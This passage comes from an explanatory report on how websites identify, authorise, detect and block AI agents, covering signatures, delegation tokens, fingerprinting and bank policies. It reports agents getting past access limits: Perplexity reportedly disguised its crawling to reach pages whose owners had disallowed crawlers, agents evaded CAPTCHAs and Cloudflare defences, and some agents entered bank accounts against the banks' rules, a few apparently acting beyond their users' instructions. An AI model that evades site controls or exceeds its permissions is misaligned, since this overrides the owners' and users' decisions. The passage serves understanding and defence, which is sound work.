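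OpenAI names four companies that verify its signatures automatically: Cloudflare, the similar company Akamai, the bot-detection company HUMAN, and the web host Vercel. Verification alone does not always give the agent access to a site. Under OpenAI's instructions, site owners who use Akamai, Cloudflare or HUMAN must also set ChatGPT to "allow", while Vercel's customers need to do nothing.

In their draft, Meunier and Major want signatures to work between an agent and a website that have had no previous contact. But Cloudflare asks the bot's owner to submit a form with the address of the key directory, and it verifies the bot's signed requests only after accepting the form. Cloudflare also restricts keys to one type, Ed25519.

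The draft's own example would fail at Cloudflare. The example's Signature-Agent header puts the label "sig" before the address, as the draft requires senders to do. According to its documentation, Cloudflare rejects this labelled form and accepts only the bare address in quotation marks, which is the form OpenAI's documentation shows. The draft permits websites to accept both forms, so a site can support both ChatGPT and newer agents. Singh encountered the same conflict and advised agents to keep sending the older, bare form for now.

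Some platforms check signatures themselves. The ticket marketplace SeatGeek added the check to its gateway, the software that receives requests before the rest of its systems. It warns against including search terms in the path, putting a second pair of quotation marks around the Signature-Agent address, and assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. Any of these mistakes changes the signature base, so a genuine ChatGPT request looks like a forgery. SeatGeek found these mistakes by running real requests through Cloudflare's open-source code and comparing the results.

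### The standard is behind schedule

Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group on 14 May 2025. After a meeting in Madrid that July, the IETF approved a working group on 23 October with three deadlines (*Web Bot Auth*, 2025). The group had until the end of April 2026 to send the signing method and a way of conveying extra information about bots to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards. Advice on running the system was due by the end of August.

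The group missed the April deadline for the signing method. It adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working group document only on 1 September 2026 and, according to the status page for that version, has not yet sent it to the steering group. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change substantially. In early September, the group's page listed no document for any of the three deadlines.

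Part of the delay came from disagreement about the purpose of the work. At the November 2025 meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution. Campbell also suggested that certificates in the encrypted connection itself might do the job at lower cost. Alissa Cooper questioned whether sites care about a bot's identity or only use it as a stand-in for behaviour, and she thought it was a poor one. Others feared that signatures would favour large, well-funded companies. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations, and David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said they had perhaps "jumped the gun". The group went back to use cases at an interim meeting in April 2026.

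Rescorla has since co-written an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). It describes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic, and limit how much it accepts, without tying any request to a particular sender. The group scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and the signature draft at its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026). Anonymous authentication might keep agents from overwhelming the kettle shop, but it would not help the shop find out whom to call about two hundred cancelled orders.

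## Which credentials tie an agent to a responsible person or company?

A website can use a Web Bot Auth signature to identify a company such as OpenAI, but not the customer behind the agent or what she allowed it to do. Several other credentials are meant to supply one or both of these missing pieces. Most of them can show that a permission is genuine, or that the same key signed two messages. It is harder to find someone reliable to vouch for the person who gave the original permission, and some of the most elaborate designs assume that someone already does.

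### What would an ID attach to?

Chan, Kolt and colleagues made an early case for such credentials in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They argued that without IDs, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it. They compared this to aircraft IDs, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about other 747s.

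For the kettle shop, an instance ID would be far more useful than a model ID. The shop could send the agent provider a list of the sessions that placed the two hundred cancelled orders, and the provider could look up the customers if it agreed to cooperate. A model ID would only narrow the search to everyone who uses products built on that model.

Existing records of models and running programs do not name a responsible person. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, a developer's description of a model, carries no cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one described. Credentials for running programs are stronger because the issuing system checks the program before issuing them.

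Many organisations do not give their agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% used shared API keys for them, which are passwords for programs. If five agents share a key, the service cannot tell which one misbehaved, and cancelling the key stops all five.

### A permission with a limit and an end date

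A delegation credential links an agent to the person who authorized it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues described one design, which extends OAuth and a related login standard with three signed records, called tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third links the two and sets out what the agent may do. South also considers OAuth's consent screen the main way consumers give agents access to their accounts.

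Suppose the kettle shop supports this kind of delegation:

1. The agent sends the shopper to the shop's own sign-in page. She logs in there, so the agent never handles her password.
2. The shop shows her what the agent wants to do. She allows it to place orders of up to $40 in total, until 18:00 on 12 December.
3. The shop signs a token that records this permission and gives it to the agent.
4. The agent finds a kettle for $36 and presents the token with the order.
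5. The shop checks its signature on the token, the identity of the agent, the price and the date. It also checks that nobody has cancelled the permission.
6. The shopper or the shop can cancel at any time, and the agent's next order then fails.

In simplified form, the token might contain:

```
agent:      shopping-agent.example
customer:   48213
may:        place orders
limit:      $40 in total
expires:    12 December 2026, 18:00
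grant:      7731
```

The shop would then treat the agent's orders as follows:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| A $36 kettle on 10 December | Accepted, with $4 left |
| A second $36 kettle an hour later | Refused, because the total would be $72 |
| A $300 espresso machine on 11 December | Refused |
| A $3 descaler on 13 December | Refused, because the permission has expired |

The shop has to keep a running total to refuse the second kettle, since the token contains the limit but not the amount already spent. This is easy for one shop, but if the same token worked at ten shops, the agent could spend $40 at each, or $400 altogether, unless the shops shared a running total. The bank that issued the shopper's card can track this spending more easily because it approves every payment on that card.

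Delegation also lets the shop sanction more precisely. If the agent is at fault, the shop can cancel grant 7731, or every grant to that agent, and still let customer 48213 shop for herself. If the customer is at fault, the shop can close her account. A shop cannot easily separate the agent from the customer when the agent logs in with her password.

This has two practical problems. South expects people to face thousands of permission requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Granting broad permission in advance would avoid the requests but give the agent more power than most tasks need. South also warns that agents operating a browser bypass controls built for programs. The $40 limit does nothing if the agent can log in as the shopper and click "buy" on the ordinary website.

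### Passing the permission on to other agents

Agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, and each handover makes it harder to establish what the user allowed. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no standard way to trace delegation across several steps.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a credential that ties an agent to a responsible person or company. In the paper's example, a traveller asks a coordinating agent called Atlas to plan a trip to Paris for two people within $5,000. She signs a token with these limits, using her private key, and allows Atlas to delegate. Atlas then gives a flight agent called Skyway a narrower token, with a budget of $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. Once the traveller has approved the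 whole plan, Atlas cancels the tokens for holding reservations and issues new ones for paying specific amounts.

An airline that receives Skyway's token can follow the signatures back through Atlas to the traveller. It should refuse the booking if any agent in the chain granted more than it had received. That rule does not fully protect the budget, because Atlas could give four agents $1,500 each. Every token would be narrower than the traveller's own, but together they would allow $6,000 of spending, so someone still has to add up the amounts.

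The traveller can cancel Atlas's token as an emergency stop, but this works only if the airline finds out. Subramanian and Sengupta explain that an airline that checks a token offline, using only the signatures and the expiry date, can't learn of a cancellation, so it keeps accepting the token until it expires. Checking every token with an online service solves this but adds a delay. They think the delay is usually worth it, and they also recommend short expiry times.

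The design also keeps the private keys away from the language model by storing them in the wallet, a separate program that signs on the agent's behalf. If hidden text on a web page hijacks the agent, the model cannot reveal the keys because it has no access to them. The hijacked agent could still send the wallet a bad purchase to approve, so the limits in the token still matter.

### Decentralised identifiers and AgentDID

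In the kettle example, the shop issued the token and already had an account for the customer. An agent that visits thousands of unfamiliar sites will often have no such account. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are meant for this situation. A DID is a string of characters that anyone can create without a central registrar, and it leads to a public document listing the owner's public keys. The W3C standardised the format, along with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about an identifier's owner, such as a university's statement that someone holds a degree.

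In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied both to AI agents. The agent's controller creates two pairs of keys. The administrative key can change the public document, and the agent uses the operational key for daily signing. If someone steals the operational key, the controller can use the administrative key to replace it and keep the same identifier. The controller records the identifier on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company runs.

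The agent next asks an issuer for credentials. The issuer checks who controls the agent, for instance through a website whose ownership it has verified. It checks which model the agent uses by looking for a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) in the agent's text. It also tests whether the agent can use the tools it lists. It then signs a credential for each claim that passes.

AgentDID is designed for agents that check other agents, but a shop could do the same check:

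1. The shop sends the agent a random value, so that an old reply will not work.
2. The agent returns its credentials with that value, signed with its operational key.
3. The shop looks up the agent's public key through its DID and checks the signature.
4. It checks that each credential belongs to this agent, has not expired, and comes from an issuer on the shop's list of trusted issuers.

AgentDID also checks the agent's current condition. The agent must complete a small task with its tools and show that its record of the conversation matches the other party's.

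Xu and colleagues measured the cost on an Ethereum test network:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering an identifier | 15.37 seconds, and an estimated $0.88 at average prices on the main network |
| Size of one credential | 1.23 kilobytes on average |
| Checking identity | About 6.5 seconds |
| Full check, including the agent's condition | About 13.5 seconds |

The full check took about as long with 50 pairs of agents at once as with one pair. A shopper might accept a 13.5-second wait at checkout, but not on each of the dozens of pages an agent opens beforehand. Most of the identity check was spent waiting for the blockchain, so a shop could probably save time by storing the answers, though it would then learn of replaced keys later.

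The experiments tested speed, not resistance to attackers. Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical proof of security, which assumes that the controller and the issuer do their jobs correctly.

### Who vouches for the first link?

The shop must decide which issuers to trust, even though AgentDID's full title describes the system as "trustless". Without a credential from a trusted issuer, a DID shows only that the visitor controls a certain key.

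Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. The AgentDID estimate of $0.88 per identifier suggests they are right. Someone who wanted to place two hundred false kettle orders could give each agent its own clean identity for $176, and would lose less than a dollar each time a site blocked one.

Ramil and colleagues add a delegation layer that ties an agent's actions to a human for a limited time. The human proves who they are through existing systems, such as an OAuth login. The tie is only as strong as that login, so an account at a bank that has checked the person's passport would be much better evidence of identity than a free email account. They also want the layer to commit collateral in advance. A deposit is attractive as a sanction because a shop could keep it without knowing whose money it was.

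Several credentials could serve as the first link in the designs above. The shop can rely on its own customer accounts, as in the kettle example. For the trip to Paris, the airline would need the traveller's public key on file before it could recognise her signature. Subramanian and Sengupta mention that the agent's company could instead hold the account with the service and bill the user later. They object that this gives the user less control over an agent that goes wrong. However, it would give the airline a company to pursue for the money.

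Two individual drafts from April 2026 take other approaches. *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026) introduces a "person server", which represents the user and vouches for them to the agent's vendor. The vendor then issues the agent's identity token. *AIP* (2026) describes a token that traces the agent's authority to a named human, and a way to revoke a compromised agent immediately. Under both drafts, somebody must still check the human, although a person server could do that once for many websites.

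If nobody vouches for the first link, the credentials still work technically but identify no one. South gives the example of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting language models to outside tools. It relied on a method that let any program register with a server and receive credentials, which produced large numbers of anonymous clients. A server can recognise such a client when it returns and cancel its access, but the operator can then register again.

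### Poppy links an agent to a customer account

The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, puts much of this into a product that ordinary shoppers can use. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents, announced it on 6 October 2026. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) also lists Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as backers. Interest widened after JPMorgan decided to keep outside agents out of customer accounts. At the time, Meta told Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, that Poppy would let companies know when an agent was acting for a customer.

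The Personal Agent Protocol's website describes the protocol as a middle way between blocking agents and letting them do anything the user can. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking.

The hotel publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on its website. The agent reads it to find out how to start a session and where the user can sign in. If the task needs an account, the user normally signs in on the hotel's own page through OAuth and decides whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. This access lasts until the user or the hotel revokes it, and it also applies when the agent browses the hotel's web pages, because the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to. That partly addresses South's worry about browser agents, if the agent chooses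 to use Poppy.

A company can also let the agent sign in with the user's own email address and password. This makes Poppy easier to adopt, but the agent or its provider then holds a password that may also work outside Poppy.

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes an outside implementation of the October draft. Each agent has its own keys, and each company receives a different ID for the same user. A hotel can therefore recognise a returning guest without learning her ID at a kettle shop. This would also stop the two businesses from comparing Poppy IDs to find out whether one person cheated them both, though a shared email or delivery address might still reveal that they dealt with the same person.

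Poppy is useful for ending one user's delegation and for choosing which personal agents a company accepts. It is less useful for limiting what an accepted agent does. According to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, the October draft offered read-only or write access and left finer limits for later. With those two settings, a shopper could not limit an agent to spending up to $40 until 12 December.

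Charles's software supports an extension in which the company proposes an important action and the user approves that exact version. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still planned when version 1.0 came out, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Without a signature, a shop that says the customer approved a $300 order has mainly its own records as evidence.

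Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a page of announcements by the company's co-founder, dates version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol to 13 November 2026. Sierra says it is enabled for all Muse users and all Shopify merchants. But *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* reports that four days later, three Shopify shops and another company, Mercury, were still publishing files for version 0.4. The two versions are incompatible, so an agent that supported only 1.0 could not have used these files. The sample is tiny and comes from the first week, and the problem may not have lasted.

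### Visa's credential for shopping agents

poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as proof of an agent's identity, and Poppy as a way to show that the customer has allowed the agent to use an account. A shop might reasonably want both, so the two overlap less than Dina suggests by calling them rivals. Dina notes that Stripe and Shopify already support Visa's protocol.

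Visa's scheme uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth. A tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the request can also include details that help the shop recognise the customer. Visa decides which agents to admit and so vouches for them. Removing an agent could affect its access to every shop that relies on Visa's approval, whereas a single shop can block it only from its own site.

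Unlike a signature, a payment card links an agent to a customer whose identity the issuing bank normally knows, even if the shop sees only a number generated for one purchase. The shop can handle a payment dispute through the card network without learning the customer's name. The card does not help with an agent that scrapes pages, posts spam or cancels its orders before paying.

### Limiting a person without knowing their name

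Tying every agent to a named person would make sanctions easier, but it would also let websites record what each person's agents read and buy. An online shop may only need to know that two hundred agents do not all belong to the same customer, and it rarely needs a customer's name for that.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing which one it is. An agent could carry such a proof from its user, but this would show only that a real person is behind the agent, not that the person approved a particular purchase.

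Personhood credentials are one use of anonymous credentials, a broader family of cryptographic methods. Suppose a shop wants to allow one order per person per day. The shopper's software computes a code from a secret number in her credential, the shop's name and the date. It also produces a proof that the code came from a valid credential, without revealing the secret number. If she sends a second agent that day, it has to present the same code, and the shop rejects it. The code is different at other shops and on other days, so nobody can use it to track her.

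The choice of what goes into the code determines which sanctions are possible:

- If the code depends on the shop and the date, the shop can limit her orders today but cannot recognise her tomorrow. It cannot ban her.
- If the code depends only on the shop, it stays the same, and the shop can ban her for good. It can also build up a history of everything she does there.
- If the code were the same everywhere, shops could share a list of banned customers, and could also combine their records about her.

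None of these codes would let the shop bill her or take her to court. To do that, the shop would need someone who can connect the code to her name, and that person could also misuse the connection.

Subramanian and Sengupta recommend a related method for agents' credentials. It lets an agent reveal only the facts a service needs and makes separate uses of a credential hard to link. The method is less suited to rationing because the service cannot tell whether two visits came from the same agent.

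People can still lend or sell their credentials. An attacker could pay two hundred people for theirs and look to the shop like two hundred genuine customers. This would almost certainly cost more than buying $176 worth of DIDs, but after a lasting ban those people, not the attacker, would lose something they could not easily replace.

### Proof-of-Agentness identifies nobody

A service built for agents may want to admit them but keep out simple scripts, which can send junk requests at almost no cost. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a kind of reverse CAPTCHA that tests whether a language model is taking part in the visit.

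The service fills a private text template with random names and values to produce a report of roughly 800 words, then asks a question about it. Its software chose the values, so it can calculate the answer directly. The visitor has to understand the text. Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models and two scripts:

| Visitor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All eight models together | 772 of 800 (96.5%) |
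| Weakest model | 85 of 100 |
| Script that picks text near matching words | 21 of 100 |
| Script that extracts facts using fixed patterns | 4 of 100 |

The models used an average of 1,647 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The service created a question and checked the answer in less than a thousandth of a second.

The script's 21% score understates the problem, because it answers in about three milliseconds and would get in after about five attempts on average if the service let it keep trying new questions. Xu and Li suggest filtering out questions that simple scripts can solve. Limiting attempts would also help, but the service would then need some way to recognise returning visitors, which raises the problem of identity again.

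Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour, without asking them anything. Twelve people and several bots and agents made 720 visits to a test shop. Four statistical classifiers labelled visits as human, bot or agent with an average accuracy of 95.8%. The best one made no mistakes in 600 test visits, and the others' only mistakes were between bots and agents. But only 24 of the test visits were human, and the bots and agents in the test were the same products as in the training data. So the results provide little evidence of how well the method would recognise an unfamiliar agent on a busy website.

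Even a perfect test would not identify anyone the shop could hold responsible. A thief's agent passes as easily as a shopper's, and Xu and Li acknowledge that an attacker can use a model to pass once and then let a script take over. More frequent tests would raise the attacker's costs, but also those of honest agents. The method can make mass abuse more expensive, but only the other credentials try to identify who is responsible for it.

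### What each credential names, and who can revoke it

| Credential | What it names | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token for an agent | The agent and the user's account on the platform | The user or the platform |
| Token signed by the user | The user's key, the agent's key and any agents in between | The user, or an agent that passed the permission on, if the platform checks online |
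| Decentralised identifier | A key, with no person or company attached | The controller can replace the key; a platform can only refuse the identifier |
| Verifiable credential in AgentDID | The agent's identifier, the issuer, and facts such as the agent's controller or model | It expires; a platform can also stop trusting the issuer |
| Poppy access | The agent and an ID for the user that only one company sees | The user or the company |
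| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent, sometimes with details about the customer | Visa, by withdrawing its approval |
| Personhood credential | One real person, without a name | The issuer; a platform can ban a lasting code |
| Proof-of-Agentness | Nobody | The platform, by ending the visit or requiring a new test |

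## Can a platform detect and block an agent that does not identify itself?

A platform can often detect such an agent. In controlled tests, researchers have told agents apart from people with almost no mistakes, using traces that agents leave whether or not they identify themselves. Blocking agents on a busy website is harder. A small error rate can shut out many real customers, and blocking an IP address also affects everyone else who uses it.

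### What an unnamed agent gives away

A fingerprint is a combination of technical details that lets a site recognise a piece of software or a device. The kettle shop gets one before it sends any pages. To set up an encrypted connection, a browser sends an opening message that lists the encryption methods and options it supports. Chrome, Firefox and a simple download script each send a different list. A widely used tool called JA4 shortens the list to a code, which the shop can compare with codes it has seen before. If the user-agent string names Chrome but the code belongs to a script, the shop has good reason to suspect the visitor.

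Connection fingerprinting works better against crude scripts than against agents, because many agents operate a real copy of Chrome. Xu and Li found that several of their automated programs had the same connection fingerprints as ordinary Chrome.

Once the page loads, a script on it can read details of the browser and the machine, such as the screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. A cloud browser may stand out because its provider runs many copies on similar machines. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents and found that ChatGPT agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to tell apart. On the same Mac, three of the seven had identical browser fingerprints.

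Behaviour was much more distinctive. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to where they clicked, while a person's pointer travels across the page. Some agents pasted their text in one go, and others typed with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far faster than any person. People's typing rhythm also varied more from one keystroke to the next.

Agents can also be slow, because they wait for the language model. In Xu and Li's test shop, the median gap between an agent's requests was 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 for simple bots. Xu and Li do not consider this timing reliable evidence, because a program's owner can easily change it.

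A site that is still unsure can set a challenge. A CAPTCHA requires the visitor to do something that used to be difficult for programs, such as picking out images. Newer versions often check the browser and its behaviour in the background, without showing a puzzle. A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's computer do a calculation, which takes almost no effort for one shopper's computer but adds up for a program that copies millions of pages. Proof-of-work therefore does little to stop an agent that opens a few dozen pages to make a purchase.

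### How accurate is detection?

Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents 1,000 times on a website they had built, where the agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Another 546 visits came from 56 students they recruited. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the data to name the agent or label the visitor as human, then tested it on the rest. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when the classifier misses visits or mislabels them.

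| What the classifier used | F1 score, all three tasks in training | F1 score on a task missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The last column is probably the better guide for a shop, whose pages will differ from those in the training data. Even those scores apply only to agents the classifier was trained to recognize. It has no label for an unfamiliar agent, so it must classify the visit as one of the seven known agents or as human.

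The study contains little evidence about false positives, or people mistaken for agents. A perfect score implies that the classifier made no such mistakes in the test data, but that data included only about 109 human visits, a fifth of the 546. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the classifier would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting all 109 right (0.99 to the power of 109 is 0.33). The students also came from one university, and visits by the same student may have been in both the training and the test data.

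Xu and Li avoided that overlap, but the 24 human visits that their classifiers labelled correctly came from only four people. A classifier that mislabels 1% of human visits as agent visits would still have a 79% chance of labelling all 24 correctly.

Detection also takes time. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six kinds of agent with 100% accuracy from complete visits to their own test site, but after only three requests the F1 score was just above 0.6. A shop can wait a minute while a visitor browses, but not on a sign-in page, where an attacker needs only a moment to try a stolen password.

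A platform may also be able to detect an agent that its defences fail to block. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents and six older automated tools on sites with defences including robots.txt, CAPTCHAs, proof-of-work and Cloudflare's free products. Some agents got past every defence, but all six had fingerprints that distinguished them from people and from each other. Settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. The study's human visits came from only two laptops, so it cannot show how often this method would mistake an ordinary shopper for an agent.

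Even when a fingerprint correctly identifies the agent product, it does not reveal who sent the agent.

### What a 1% error rate does

Suppose the kettle shop gets 100,000 visits a day and agents make 1% of them. Its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people.

The detector flags 990 of the 1,000 agent visits and 990 of the 99,000 human visits. If the shop blocks every flagged visitor, half of those blocked are people. If 3% of visitors normally buy a $40 kettle, the shop loses about 30 sales a day, worth nearly $1,200.

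The result depends heavily on how common agents are:

| Agents' share of visits | False-positive rate | Agents blocked | People blocked | People as a share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 990 | 99 | 9% |

Agents made less than 1% of purchases on the Black Friday weekend, so many shops are probably closer to the top row of this table than to the third. As agents become more common, a larger share of the same detector's flags will be correct, even if the detector itself has not improved.

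Detection errors probably won't affect all customers equally. Someone who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse, or controls the computer by voice, may look like an agent on every visit. A 1% error rate could then mean that the same customers are always blocked.

A shop can reduce the harm to people it wrongly flags by giving flagged visitors a challenge instead of refusing them. A person then loses a few seconds but can still make the purchase. However, some agents solve the challenges, and Fayolle and colleagues warn that combining several can make a site much less usable for people. The shop could also let all visitors browse and check only logins and payments, where a mistake about an agent does more harm.

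### Blocking an address, a network or many sites' visitors

The simplest block refuses all requests from one IP address. It can stop a badly behaved program on a fixed server within seconds, but it is much weaker against a cloud browser on rented machines. The agent may return from a different address, and the blocked address may pass to another customer who has done nothing wrong.

The shop can instead block every address that a cloud company holds. Few shoppers browse from a data centre, so this may cost the shop few sales. It will also block harmless services that use those addresses, such as a tool that checks whether the shop's website is working, unless the shop makes exceptions.

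Residential proxies weaken both blocks by relaying traffic through home internet connections, so the website sees a household's address. Fayolle and colleagues observed two cloud-based agents arriving from 34 and 35 networks. A lookup service classed only 1% to 2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses. By contrast, ChatGPT agent always came from a single network. If the shop blocks a proxy's address, it may shut out a family who never used the agent. It can't reasonably block the whole network of a large home internet provider.

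An agent that runs on the shopper's own computer has no separate address to block. The shop can only refuse the shopper's connection, which also stops her from shopping by hand.

A content delivery network keeps copies of websites' pages on servers around the world and relays requests to the sites. Many of the companies that run these networks also filter traffic. Cloudflare, the best-known example, served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. Because it handles traffic for so many sites, it can detect a program that makes only a few requests to each of thousands of them. It can then protect all of them with one new rule, although a mistake can also block a person from all of them.

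Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent their seven agents to the site again. Six completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, an agent from Meta, probably because Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products, and it predates Precursor, which Cloudflare announced in July 2026. Xu and Li describe Precursor as a system that analyses a visitor's behaviour throughout a session.

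### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Cloudflare also keeps a list of verified bots, which its customers can choose to let through. In August 2025, it removed Perplexity from the list and accused the company of crawling websites without identifying itself.

Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them by name. To test this, Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers described their content in detail.

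Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, further requests arrived with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, from changing networks and from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT fetched robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared traffic.

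Perplexity dismissed the accusation as a publicity exercise. Like OpenAI and Google, it distinguished fetching a page for a user from crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers to many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

The test is strong evidence that Perplexity's service obtained pages whose owner had told crawlers not to access them, since the content was not available elsewhere. The argument that a user asked for the page bears only on whether this was acceptable. The estimate of millions of requests is less certain because Cloudflare had to attribute that traffic by fingerprint, and visits from a rented cloud browser can look the same whichever customer sent them. Kang and colleagues nevertheless cite the case as an observed example of a company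 impersonating ordinary users.

Removal from the list was a sanction on the agent provider itself, because it affected Perplexity's standing with many websites at once. It seems to have had little effect on Perplexity's browser agent, Comet. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 test, Cloudflare blocked requests from Perplexity's servers, but Comet ran on the user's computer and finished all three tasks. Amazon also tried to block Comet by technical means, and later sued.

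### American banks block outside agents

Banks have more reason than shops to accept some false positives, because a mistaken transfer can cost a customer far more than a mistaken purchase. In October 2026, several large American banks said or indicated that they were keeping outside agents out of customers' accounts.

JPMorgan Chase was the most explicit. On 13 October, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and the bank. A spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's banking credentials. The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect accounts to other apps without giving those apps the password.

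The brokerage Charles Schwab gave a different reason for blocking agents. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, said it wanted control over authentication and "the experience". He received a daily count of blocked agents and said the number was small because few people were using agents for their finances.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, said on 22 October that agents were still getting into bank accounts. Most had the customer's permission and password, but their access broke the banks' rules. Some had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was difficult to tell one agent from another, or to know whether a customer had authorised an agent.

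The reports support different claims about different banks:

| Company | Reported measure |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refuses agents that log in with customers' credentials |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents from its platforms |
| Bank of America and Citi | Restrict third-party agents |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents |
| Wells Fargo | Trying to contain the risk, according to Mills; Daly later counted it among the banks that restrict or block agents |

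*Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) links to the Axios report for this claim, so it may not be separate evidence about Wells Fargo.

Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This is consistent with its decision to block agents, because a bank can act before anything has gone wrong, and an agent that follows its user's instructions is not rogue even if the bank forbids it. The statement is a reason not to take the Axios report as evidence that rogue agents had entered every bank it named, although a bank that struggles to recognise agents might miss some.

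#### Who pays when the customer shared the password?

In a Reuters report republished by Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a person in the banking industry said that banks usually flag and stop transactions by agents using passwords that customers have shared. If one goes through, however, the bank cannot treat it as unauthorised, because the customer supplied the credentials.

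Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password and asks it to pay a $120 electricity bill. The agent misreads the amount and sends $1,200. She let the agent into the account but did not want that payment. The bank forbids customers to share passwords, and it recorded a correct login. The agent provider may say that she approved the payment, and the model vendor has no contract with the bank.

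Regulation E, the American rules on electronic transfers, limits what customers lose through unauthorised payments. This protection generally excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless she has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. How the word "person" applies to an AI agent is unsettled. A customer has much stronger protection if a thief steals her password than if she shares it, but the bank's login records might look almost the same in both cases.

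This gives banks a reason to prefer access that does not involve the password. Mills reports that most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. Muse already uses the financial data company Plaid to show balances, transactions and investments. In August 2026, the German broker Scalable Capital went further and let users place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Users had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

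Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, told Daly that limiting agents was the right decision while they lacked verifiable credentials. The alliance develops authentication standards, so he has an interest in that conclusion. But a credential with a $120 limit would have let the bank refuse the $1,200 payment.

#### Did the banks' blocks reach Meta?

When a bank blocks an agent, the customer is affected first, because she has to do her banking herself. The agent's provider loses out only if the missing function makes its product less attractive or forces it to make a change.

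By mid-October, there was little sign of this at Meta. The company declined to tell Hong whether Muse could keep offering financial help if more banks shut agents out, and pointed to Poppy, which it had announced before Dimon spoke. Schwab had blocked only a small number of visits, which also suggests that few customers were missing the service yet. JPMorgan's policy left open banking in place, so Muse may still have been able to show an account balance. The banks may have limited Muse's future uses more than its existing ones.

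### Doubao's phone assistant had to change

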